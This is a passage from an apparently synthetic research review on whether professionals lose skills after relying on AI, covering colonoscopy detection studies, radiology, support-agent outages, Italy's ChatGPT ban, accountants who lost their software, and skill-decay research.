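If CADe had the same effect in both countries, a gap at least this wide would occur about 7% of the time. This is weak evidence of a real difference and does not meet the usual 5% threshold. Both intervals include odds ratios from 0.76 to 0.89. If the true odds ratio were 0.85, the Polish ADR would have fallen from 28.4% to about 25%, about half the published drop.

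So the Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish study. It does make a loss as large as the Polish one less likely to be typical, since 0.69 lies outside its interval for experienced endoscopists. The studies also measured different things in different circumstances:

| | Poland | Norway | Yokohama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | ADR | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | ADR |
| Software | Olympus system | GI Genius (Medtronic) | EndoBRAIN-EYE (Olympus) |
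| When endoscopists worked without AI | On days when it was off | After it had gone completely | In rooms that didn't have it |
| Exposure to AI | About three months | On average 93 colonoscopies each (inexperienced) or 181 (experienced) | Up to three years |

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. CADe mostly helps with small growths, so if endoscopists stop looking for those themselves, detection of small growths should decline most. The Norwegian measure excludes growths under 5 mm. In Poland, too, detection of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Both results would make sense if endoscopists had become worse only at spotting tiny polyps. The Yokohama study is evidence against this, because its ADR included tiny adenomas and did not decline.

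Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI, while the Polish endoscopists had not. They suggest that skill might decline while people alternate between working with and without AI, then recover once they stop using it. But the Yokohama endoscopists also alternated, for up to three years, apparently without a decline. Alternating can't be enough to cause a decline, unless something about the Polish arrangement made alternating more harmful.

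The study with the shortest exposure to CADe, about three months, found the largest loss, in clinics whose patients changed when Poland suspended screening. If using CADe gradually weakened the habit of searching, the endoscopists who used it longest should have lost the most. This result also makes the change in patients a more likely explanation for much of the Polish fall, though differences in software, or in how much people trusted it, could have contributed.

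The Norwegian trial is the most relevant of these studies to backup capability because it removed AI completely, as an outage would. The experienced endoscopists performed about as well without CADe as they had before it was introduced, helped by having done at least 1,000 colonoscopies without it. The trial therefore provides little evidence about endoscopists who will have used CADe since their first day. The evidence on that group comes from three people in Kraków.

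### Radiologists, surgeons and other clinicians

Very little research outside colonoscopy examines how clinicians perform after AI is taken away. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched four databases in July and August 2026 and accepted studies of doctors in any specialty who made diagnoses without AI after a period of using it. It reports direct evidence from only one, the Polish study. That count is too low, because the Yokohama study and the Norwegian trial were already out. A single author chose the studies and did not aim to be exhaustive, so work in other specialties may be missing too.

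Research on radiologists has concentrated on what happens when AI is present and wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

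In another experiment, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without its help and 39% with it.

These large effects show that radiologists rely on AI while they have it, but the studies didn't test what happens after it is withdrawn. Radiologists know to search the whole image when their AI is switched off, but they don't know that anything is wrong when it misses a cancer. In the British experiment, only the readers working alone did well.

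Large screening trials could provide better evidence. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two readers in the standard way. Standard reading found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women among the first 80,033 participants and 5.0 per 1,000 in the whole trial, with no obvious decline. These rates would be evidence about unaided skill only if the same radiologists read mammograms for both groups, as the Yokohama endoscopists worked in both kinds of room. Even then, one reader could catch a cancer the other missed, which would hide the lapse.

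*Augmentation or erosion?* covers diagnosis, so it can't show whether anyone has tested surgeons who lost AI guidance during operations. In the other trials with doctors that it includes, the AI was also available during the test. One gave 50 physicians difficult written cases with or without GPT-4, and another gave 44 physicians a chatbot whose advice was sometimes deliberately wrong. Neither trial then retested the same physicians without the AI.

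The colonoscopy studies are hard to interpret because endoscopists don't examine the same patients before and after getting AI. Radiology could avoid this problem because a hospital can keep a set of old scans whose outcomes it knows. It could split the scans into two equally difficult halves and have its radiologists read one half before it adopts AI and the other a year later with the AI off. A hospital that hasn't adopted AI could do the same readings for comparison.

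## Outages, bans and discontinued systems at work

When an AI system crashes, a government blocks it or an employer replaces it, people have to do their usual work without it. They get little warning, and their mistakes affect real customers. Records of these periods come closer than any experiment to showing whether workers can still do the job without the system. But the records are harder to interpret than experiments, because workers can often find another tool.

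### Support agents when the AI crashed

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large business software company. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from American small-business owners by online chat. A typical chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong. During the study, 1,636 of the agents had an assistant built on GPT-3 that followed each conversation and suggested replies.

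Agents resolved 15% more problems per hour once they had the assistant. To find out whether they had learned from it or only relied on it, Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied its outages. The developer's technical reports covered the most serious ones, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. The researchers used these reports to identify periods when a large share of chats had no suggestions. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system with a load test, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%.

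Compared with before agents had the assistant, chats were 10–15% shorter while it was working and 15–25% shorter during outages. Agents who had used it for only a month when an outage began were hardly faster than before they got it, but after three months of use they were clearly faster.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues interpret the agents' faster work during outages as learning. Agents who had only relied on the assistant should have returned to their old speed without it, and agents whose skills had eroded should have been slower than before. The gains also depended on how agents had used the assistant in their first month. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely soon became faster, even during outages, while those who had often ignored it were no faster during outages than before they got it, regardless of how long they had had access.

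The size of the effect is doubtful. Taken literally, the figures imply that agents worked faster without the assistant than with it, so something else probably shortened chats during outages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that outages were rare, which makes the estimates noisy, and that customers may have brought different problems then. Outages also didn't affect every agent. Those who had logged in before a crash could still have been getting suggestions, which would make unaided work look better than it was.

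Easier problems can't explain the whole pattern, because they should also have shortened chats for the agents who ignored suggestions. Agents weren't randomly assigned to follow the assistant's advice, so a more serious alternative is that those who were keen to improve were also more willing to try the suggestions, and would have improved anyway.

The outage analysis also covers only speed. The company's records did not show whether the problem was solved in each chat, so an agent who gave up early would look efficient. The share of problems solved did not fall on average when the assistant was available, which is mildly reassuring about the outages too.

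Most of the benefit went to newcomers. Agents with more than a year in the job solved no more problems per hour with the assistant than without it, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. The outage results don't separate newcomers from veterans, so the newcomers' gains could mask a loss of skill among the veterans.

### Learning from suggested replies

The assistant could not send anything to customers itself, so agents had to read each suggestion and then use it, edit it or ignore it. On average, they used 38% of the suggestions, and they then saw how customers reacted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think agents learned this way, since an agent has to try a warmer tone or an extra diagnostic question to discover that it works.

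The suggestions were also good examples because the developer had trained the system on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of the company's best agents. Before the assistant was introduced, agents had a short weekly session with a manager, who often just told them which of their figures were too low. The assistant showed them what a better agent might write to the customer they were dealing with.

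Support agents could learn from these replies much as volunteers learned from the edited cover letters. Copying a good reply gives them practice in most of the skill, because the job is largely knowing what to ask and how to say it.

Agents also kept practising without help, because the assistant offered nothing in 30–40% of chats on a normal day. This made working through an outage familiar. Agents also had reason to keep up their speed during an outage, since managers estimated that performance bonuses made up 20–40% of a typical agent's pay. Volunteers in the short laboratory experiments with fractions had no such incentive.

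These conditions depend on a tool that suggests replies for agents to read or edit. If an AI handled whole conversations by itself, these results would be weak evidence of how agents would cope without it.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. Programmers in neighbouring countries kept their access, so economists could compare their public work on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, with that of programmers in Italy.

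Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. That figure covers only releases, which are versions of a program ready for other people to install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4% published a release on a given day, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. The 95% interval is very wide, from a fall of about 10% to one of about 90%. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect.

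*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced an earlier, weaker analysis of Italy's ChatGPT ban. It used data on more than 36,000 people in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, and compared the four working days before the ban with the first four after it began. Overall, Italians were no less likely to produce something on a given day. The 95% interval runs from about 4% less likely to 9% more likely, which rules out a large drop. Italians closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests attached to a project. On an average day 1.4% of users closed one, and the ban cut that by roughly a third.

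Less experienced users (those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later) became 8–9% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect peaked two days after the ban and then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that they couldn't easily spot or fix. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong. They also mention a simpler possibility, that ChatGPT was a distraction. In either case, the result applies to the models of early 2023, which made far more programming mistakes than current ones.

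The ban looks more harmful over a longer period. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Italian users' output, measured by new projects, saved changes to code and proposals to add code to a project, fell by 6.4% during the ban. Less experienced developers lost the most output, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

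Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to timing. Developing software takes weeks of design, coding, testing and feedback, so four days may be too short to show the effect of losing a tool. This explanation is reasonable, but the studies also measured different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether a person produced anything that day, so someone who did slightly less every day would still count as active. A longer period also gives unrelated differences between countries more time to affect the result.

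Bonabi and colleagues also report that "skill acquisition", measured by whether developers started using programming languages that were new to them, fell by 8.4% during the ban. As in the Trio experiment, however, a developer can produce code with AI without learning much. Fewer people tried new languages without the chatbot, but this measure doesn't capture how much those who tried them with it had learned.

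### Disrupted habits and lost skill

Suppose a programmer fixed 10 bugs a week before she used ChatGPT and 12 a week with it. In the first week of the ban, she spends half a day of her five-day week looking for a way around it, and fixes 9. Her output is 25% lower than the week before and 10% lower than before she ever used AI. She has forgotten nothing, and the 10% drop comes from the lost half day, but someone who saw only her output might attribute it to lost skill.

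Many Italians looked for a way around the ban, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the country a user is connecting from. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) estimate that Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, on the first working day of the ban. The increase faded over the next three days. During that week, the number of Italians using "bridges", hard-to-block entry points to the anonymity network Tor, rose by nearly 10%. These figures cover all internet users, not just programmers, but Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the time spent on workarounds was the likely cause of the two-day fall in releases.

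Workarounds also make the recovery hard to interpret. If output returns to normal within days, people may have gone back to working by hand without trouble, regained access to ChatGPT, or switched to another tool. GitHub Copilot and the chatbots Claude and Bard were still available in Italy. Bonabi and colleagues report checks suggesting that VPNs and rival chatbots made little difference to their results, but the ban still tested the loss of one tool rather than work without AI.

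Skills had had little time to fade. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when Italy blocked it, and most of the programmers had learned to code without it. Comparing their output during the ban with their output in autumn 2022, before ChatGPT's release, would have been more informative about skill than comparing it with the weeks just before the ban. Even then, the averages would mix people who depended on ChatGPT with people who had never tried it. If a third of the Italian developers used it for coding, a 6.4% fall overall would mean a fall of about 19% among those users.

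### More recent outages

Researchers now have many more outages to study. Ookla, a company that tracks internet services, counted the days when American users reported more than ten times the usual number of problems with an AI app. Across four major apps, it found 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 (ICTbusiness, *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, 2026).

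*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) examines 21 complete ChatGPT outages during American stock-market hours in 2023 and 2024. It compares trading in each five-minute interval of an outage with trading in the same stock at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. This controls for daily trading patterns and lasting differences between companies.

The research concerns whether AI affects how small investors trade, rather than job performance, but the same method would suit a support centre or a software company. The main difficulty would be postponed work. If a programmer took an early lunch during a one-hour outage, the records would show the same lost output as if she had tried and failed to work without AI.

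Other researchers have studied how people feel about losing AI. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) is a diary study of how office workers experienced going without it. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* analyses Reddit discussions of the worldwide ChatGPT outage in December 2024, and finds that people relied on it emotionally as well as practically. People who post about an outage are presumably those who miss the service most. Their posts are evidence of how dependent they feel, which may differ a good deal from how well they can work without AI.

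### Accountants who lost their software

The clearest case of workers who could not do their job without a tool involves ordinary accounting software. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees that keeps accounts for other companies. From 2008 to 2015, its accountants used a specialised program to manage clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and cars. (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, had put the period at over a decade.)

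Accountants record the yearly loss in value of fixed assets as depreciation. In the firm's country, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the amount in its tax return. If a company buys a machine for €100,000, writes off €10,000 in its accounts in the first year and claims €25,000 on its tax return, the accountant has to record the €15,000 difference and track it in later years. Otherwise, the mismatch grows and becomes hard to trace.

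Accountants entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method, and the program produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. It reflected changes in the law and supplied answers to questions the tax office might ask. One accountant admitted to simply copying and pasting these answers.

In 2015, managers replaced the program with a general accounting system that had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do that work in Excel. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about balance sheets that didn't add up. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because the accountants no longer knew that this step existed. When the head of the unit asked one of them where some figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report.

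### Seven years without a warning

The loss had gone unnoticed because the program was reliable. Before 2008, the tax office had often asked about errors and unclear entries, but its questions almost stopped once the program was in place. The accountants took this as a sign that all was well and stopped checking the reports, although they were legally responsible for them. The program could display the reasoning behind its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at it.

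Managers had made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and passing them on to the others. They encouraged but did not require the rest to attend outside training, and they never tested anyone's skills. One accountant recalled not paying attention during internal training because the program already handled the details. The designated expert was unhappy with the decision to drop the program and left soon afterward, taking much of the remaining knowledge with them.

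The firm first hired consultants from the program's maker, who traced the missing differences and produced correct reports. The accountants then used old client records and spreadsheets extracted from the program to work out what it had been doing. They studied tax law and the program's manual, asked colleagues in other departments and worked through example cases together. Managers made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write their own instructions. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

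Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute the loss of skill to how people deal with a tedious task. People can either practise until it becomes easy or hand it to a program. The program brings relief at once, so they pay less attention and their skill fades. The task then becomes even harder to do by hand, which gives them more reason to rely on the program. Similarly, the firm sees good results, so it spends little effort on maintaining skills.

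### Deskilling and failure to learn in one office

Deskilling describes some of the accountants better than others. Sue, as the study calls her, had 15 years at the firm and extensive experience with fixed assets, so her difficulties after the change fit the term. On the difficult parts of the work, Amy and Mary are better described as having failed to learn. They had started in the department around the time the program arrived and could handle standard cases, but they had never acquired Sue's deeper knowledge and had little reason to while the program did those parts.

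The evidence for both comes from interviews rather than tests. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss of skill themselves, and asked them to recall events going back years. Outsiders noticed the errors, but nobody counted them or compared them with the number the accountants had made before 2008. Errors had been common then, so some of those after 2015 may have been a return to the old level. The departure of the designated expert and the switch to an unfamiliar system probably caused some of them too.

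The firm is also atypical. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues were studying automation more generally, and focused on this problem after three experienced accountants told them they were struggling. An office that changed programs without trouble is unlikely to have led to the same study. One such case proves that a competent team can forget an essential part of its job without anyone noticing, and it gives a believable account of how, but it can't show how often this happens. The researchers derived the loop of growing reliance from the same interviews it explains, so it needs testing at other firms.

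### Why the agents coped and the accountants did not

| | Support agents | Italian programmers | Accountants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with the tool | Months | Four months at most | Seven years |
| What they saw of its reasoning | Suggested replies and links to documents, without reasons | Code, with explanations if they asked | Finished reports, with an explanation function they rarely used |
| Had done the task themselves | Yes, and still did in many chats | Mostly yes | One with long experience; others only in standard cases |
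| Work without the tool | Faster than before they had it | No overall change over four days; 6.4% less over four weeks | Left out a required step and needed outside help |

The most obvious difference is how long each group relied on its system, since people have far more time to forget in seven years than in a few months. But the three groups differ in so many other ways that the effect of this difference can't be isolated. After seven years, the agents might look more like the accountants, particularly if by then the company had hired people who had never worked without the assistant.

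Seeing the tool's reasoning seems to have mattered less than one might expect. The accountants ignored the explanations available to them. They could submit a report without understanding it, and for seven years they had no practical need to understand it. The agents apparently learned from suggestions that came without reasons, but they had to deal with each suggestion before continuing the conversation.

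Customer support agents also got feedback much sooner than the accountants did. An agent who asked the wrong question during an outage would find out from the customer within minutes and could try another. The accountants learned of their omission months later, from the tax agency and their clients, after the faulty balance sheets had gone out.

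## How long a loss lasts and whether people notice it

The accountants took about two years to rebuild what they had forgotten, and for the seven years before that they hadn't known anything was missing. Both facts matter for backup capability. A hospital can cope with an AI outage much better if its doctors need an hour to get used to working without AI than if they need months. It can also arrange cover if it knows its staff can't manage alone, but if it wrongly believes they can, it may not find out until patients are harmed.

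### When the studies tested people

Most withdrawal tests come soon after people lose the AI, and few researchers test the same people again.

| Study | Time from losing AI to first test | Later tests of the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Seconds | None |
| Wu and colleagues | Minutes | None |
| Shen and Tamkin | Minutes | None |
| Bastani and colleagues | Same session | Three more exams, with AI practice before each |
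| Lira and colleagues | Same session | One day later: lead of d = 0.38 became 0.41 |
| Bergh and colleagues | Same session | Two days later: 12 points behind became 13 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Same session | One week later: 7.2 points ahead became 3.9 |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | One day | One week later: 2 points behind became 9 ahead |
| Barcaui | 45 days | None |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Probably days | Three months of records, with AI still in use on other days |
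| Pedersen and colleagues | Straight after removal | Colonoscopies over a long final phase, combined into one average |
| Rinta-Kahila and colleagues | No test | Interviews about the two years after removal |

Only Bergh and colleagues found a clear loss and retested the same people while still withholding AI, and they stopped after 48 hours. In the other studies with repeated tests, the first test showed a gain or no clear difference, so they can't show how long a loss lasts. The gain at Middlebury appeared to halve, but that could be due to chance.

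Some studies cover years, such as Rismanchian and colleagues' research on American placement tests and research on exams in China, but students could keep using AI throughout. Fan found no study of meaningful scale that links people's usage records for general-purpose chatbots to their later scores without AI.

### How skills fade without practice

Research on how skills fade without practice is much older than research on AI. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined results from 53 articles, most of them laboratory studies. Researchers typically trained people, tested them immediately, and tested them again after a period without practice.

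| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | None |
| 1–7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | 1.27 |

Arthur and colleagues summarise this as a loss that grows from almost nothing to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year, but their own figures don't rise steadily. The 1.4 matches the result for three to six months, and the loss after one to three months is smaller than the loss within a week. They report a correlation of −0.51 between the length of the gap and the later score, but it shrinks to about −0.07 without the three same-day results. Time surely matters, but the studies also differed in what they taught and how thoroughly, so it is hard to see a smooth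 curve.

They also misread their main figure, a loss of 1.4 standard deviations, writing that after a year people performed at less than 92% of their earlier level. The drop is much larger than that if scores follow a bell curve, because the average person would then score below about 92% of people who have just finished training.

A later meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), drew on 457 reports and treated time as a continuous variable. It covers only skills with a physical component. On measures of accuracy, the loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month, or nearly one standard deviation a year. People lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months on measures of accuracy and about 13 months on measures of speed.

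Skill at tasks that mainly require thinking seems to fade faster than skill at physical tasks. Arthur and colleagues found average losses of 1.15 standard deviations for thinking tasks and 0.75 for physical ones. They also found larger losses in accuracy (1.00) than in speed (0.32), in line with the later review.

The evidence is mixed on whether people retain fixed procedures, such as checklists, better than open-ended tasks. Arthur and colleagues found that they do, but the open-ended tasks in their meta-analysis were mostly mental, which may explain the difference. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, found the opposite.

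Changed conditions may also make a skill harder to use, and someone who has always worked with an AI faces changed conditions when it is withdrawn. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 2.07 standard deviations when the later test took place in conditions unlike the training, and 0.94 when the conditions were similar. Only four results involved different conditions, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

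Most people who use AI still do the task, so these disuse figures can't simply be applied to them. An endoscopist with computer-aided detection still steers the tube and inspects the lining, and the support agents still handled many chats without suggestions. Such practice should slow the decay. The figures are more relevant when someone hands over part of the job completely, as a programmer might with debugging.

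### Relearning and first learning

People can often relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. In the 1880s, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and relearned them after different delays. After a month, relearning a list still took him about a fifth less time than learning it the first time.

Robert and Elizabeth Bjork's 1992 theory of disuse offers an explanation. It distinguishes how well someone has learned something from how easily they can recall it at the moment. Disuse makes a well-learned skill hard to recall but leaves the underlying learning in place, so a little practice can restore access. Someone who never learned the skill needs the full original training. Arthur and colleagues make a similar point when they call retention a moot issue if people learned little in the first place.

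Suppose a hospital's drug-dose calculator fails, and two nurses each get half of their calculations right by hand. One calculated doses by hand for ten years before the hospital bought the software. The other has always used the software and is partly guessing. After an hour with worked examples, the experienced nurse may be back to normal, while the newer nurse has only begun to learn the method. A second test at that point would show a difference that the first did not.

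People who once passed a test may not recover their skill quickly. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, the dissertation behind the later meta-analysis, cites evidence that simple refresher exercises often fail to restore soldiers' ability to operate a tank's gunnery position or missile launcher. Tatel also cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a first-aid and basic life-support test two years after qualifying. That figure shows how much a certificate can overstate current skill, but it doesn't measure how fast the students could have relearned.

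How long a loss lasts after AI use probably depends on its cause. A lapse in attention could pass within days. An endoscopist who had lost the ability to recognise flat growths would need practice with feedback, since nobody tells them about the growths they miss. A trainee who had never learned to recognise flat growths would need even longer.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* advises researchers to separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the test. A score averaged over twenty attempts can hide a poor start. When people serve as the backup for an AI, their first few attempts show how well they would cope if it failed, and their improvement over later attempts shows how soon they would be competent again. Withdrawal studies could report both by scoring early and late attempts separately.

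### An argument that people won't notice

Brooke Macnamara, a psychologist who studies expertise, and her colleagues argued in 2024 that AI may speed up skill decay and hinder learning without people realising it. Their argument has five main premises:

1. Skills fade when people don't use them, and skills that demand more thinking fade faster.
2. A tool can leave a skill unused even though the person is still doing the job.
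3. AI takes over more of the thinking than older automation did, so it leaves more skill unused.
4. Beginners can perform well with AI without learning what they would have learned by working alone.
5. People judge their skill partly by their results, and good results with AI hide what they have lost or failed to learn.

When they wrote, Macnamara and her colleagues knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' own skills. Their best evidence came from pilots who had learned to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers using a high level of automation. These pilots had kept flying but no longer did much of the thinking that flying used to require. In a study by Casner and colleagues, their instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but mostly intact. They had much more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, remembering the next steps and recognising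 failed instruments.

Research on disuse supports the claim that skills fade without practice, and that mental skills tend to fade faster than physical ones. Researchers have since tested directly whether AI hinders beginners' learning, with mixed results. It hindered the Turkish pupils who used a plain chatbot and the programmers learning Trio, but helped the Middlebury students and the cover-letter writers.

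Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), including Macnamara, cite the Polish endoscopy study in their short review *Is AI making us stupid?* as evidence that AI may cause established skills to decay. This is the weakest part of their case, because changes in the clinics' patients might explain much of the fall in performance. They are more optimistic about basic abilities such as working memory and attention, which change little even when people train them. If they are right, people who use AI may lose particular skills without becoming worse at thinking in general.

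Nobody seems to have tested whether AI causes more skill decay than other automation. The accountants are a reason to doubt that it does, since their software wasn't AI. How much of the work people hand over may matter more than whether the tool is AI.

The claim about awareness is the hardest to test because researchers need to measure both a person's skill and what that person believes about it. Cash and colleagues list AI's effect on people's knowledge of their own abilities as an open question. They also ask whether people might mistake an AI's output for their own thinking, and how often people would need refresher training to maintain a skill.

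### Estimates and measured scores

The best evidence so far comes from students, and it is mixed. In Turkey, pupils who had practised with a plain chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less. At Middlebury, students with AI access learned more without feeling that they had. Contractor and Reyes asked students to rate their knowledge of the topic from 0 to 10 before and after studying. Ratings rose from 1.56 to 4.79 in the group without AI and by almost the same amount in the AI group, which had higher test scores.

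The Middlebury students noticed that they were forgetting. In the group without AI, self-ratings fell by about a point over the following week, and test scores fell too. Contractor and Reyes also asked everyone to estimate how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their scores. On average, students who'd had AI access came close to the measured effect, while those without it overestimated the benefit. Experience with AI may therefore help people judge its effect on them, at least when that effect is positive. It would be more worrying if people could recognise gains but not losses, which this trial can't test.

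*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) assigned 85 people to use either a standard chatbot or one of three versions designed to make them think. People with the standard chatbot felt they understood a lot but learned the least. Those given guided hints learned the most. A version that offered "future-self explanations" brought people's confidence closest to their actual understanding but took more mental effort. All four groups used AI, so the experiment can't show whether people who study without it judge their own understanding more accurately.

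People don't always feel confident after using AI. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned about a topic from either an AI or a Google search, then wrote advice for a friend without help. The AI group learned less, gave less useful advice, and felt less ownership of what they knew. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) suggests that students in a university proof course may have used AI to check finished homework without feeling better prepared for unfamiliar problems. That feeling would be consistent with their exam results, which AI access had not measurably improved.

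People can also overrate their performance while using AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two studies in which people solved logic problems from a law-school admissions test. In the first, AI raised scores by about three points, but people still rated their performance about four points too high. They were judging answers they had produced with AI, so this doesn't show that they would misjudge their ability to work alone. Using those results to predict how they would do without AI could mislead them, though, because assisted scores in the logic-puzzle study overestimated later solo performance.

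People may also overestimate how much they practise. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people given the option of AI help used it more often than the average prediction, especially on easy tasks. A doctor who remembers handling the difficult cases alone might overlook dozens of routine ones that the AI handled, which may have been most of the doctor's chances to practise.

Researchers could easily check whether people notice a loss by asking them to predict their score just before a test without AI. They would also need to ask a group that never had AI assistance, because people often overrate themselves. Suppose the AI group predicts 70% and scores 57%, while the never-assisted group predicts 78% and scores 74%. The AI group overestimates its score by 13 points, which is 9 more than the other group. Nobody seems to have made this comparison with experienced professionals,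 although Macnamara and her colleagues worried about them most.

### Surveys of worry

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, June 2026) reported that 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. The figures come from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report*, for which Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors, 152 nurses and 254 patients in March 2026. Wolters Kluwer has a commercial interest in concerns about unreliable AI because it sells UpToDate, a medical reference service that the report mentions as a trusted source for checking AI answers.

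In the published wording, respondents were asked "How concerned are you about deskilling?", not whether they expected to lose their own skills. Among patients, 68% were concerned, nearly the same share as among nurses, although most patients have no clinical skills to lose. Many doctors and nurses may likewise have been thinking of colleagues, trainees or the profession as a whole. Healthcare Dive more accurately reported that clinicians named skill loss among the greatest risks of AI.

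Of the same doctors and nurses, 74% were concerned about deskilling, but 73% said they were somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an AI's answer was clinically valid without checking another source. Wolters Kluwer did not test whether they could.

The wording of the answers can also make people appear more worried than they are. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 88% of 1,692 physicians were concerned about skill loss, but that figure includes those who were only "mildly" concerned. Concern was greater among physicians with less than ten years in practice, who may fear never learning certain skills or may be more concerned because they have more of their careers ahead of them.

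None of these answers measures loss. A doctor can worry about deskilling before ever using AI, and 43% of the doctors in Wolters Kluwer's 2025 survey had never used it at work. If Macnamara and her colleagues are right, worry could be lowest among the people who have lost the most skill, because their good results with AI reassure them.

Discomfort without AI is weak evidence of lost skill, because people can dislike working without a tool and still perform well without it. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, as saying, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable."

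People can also be right that a skill is being lost but wrong about how much the loss matters. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, said at the same event that he once feared younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they can deal with many of those complications without opening it. But a surgeon whose robot fails during an operation may still need the old skill.
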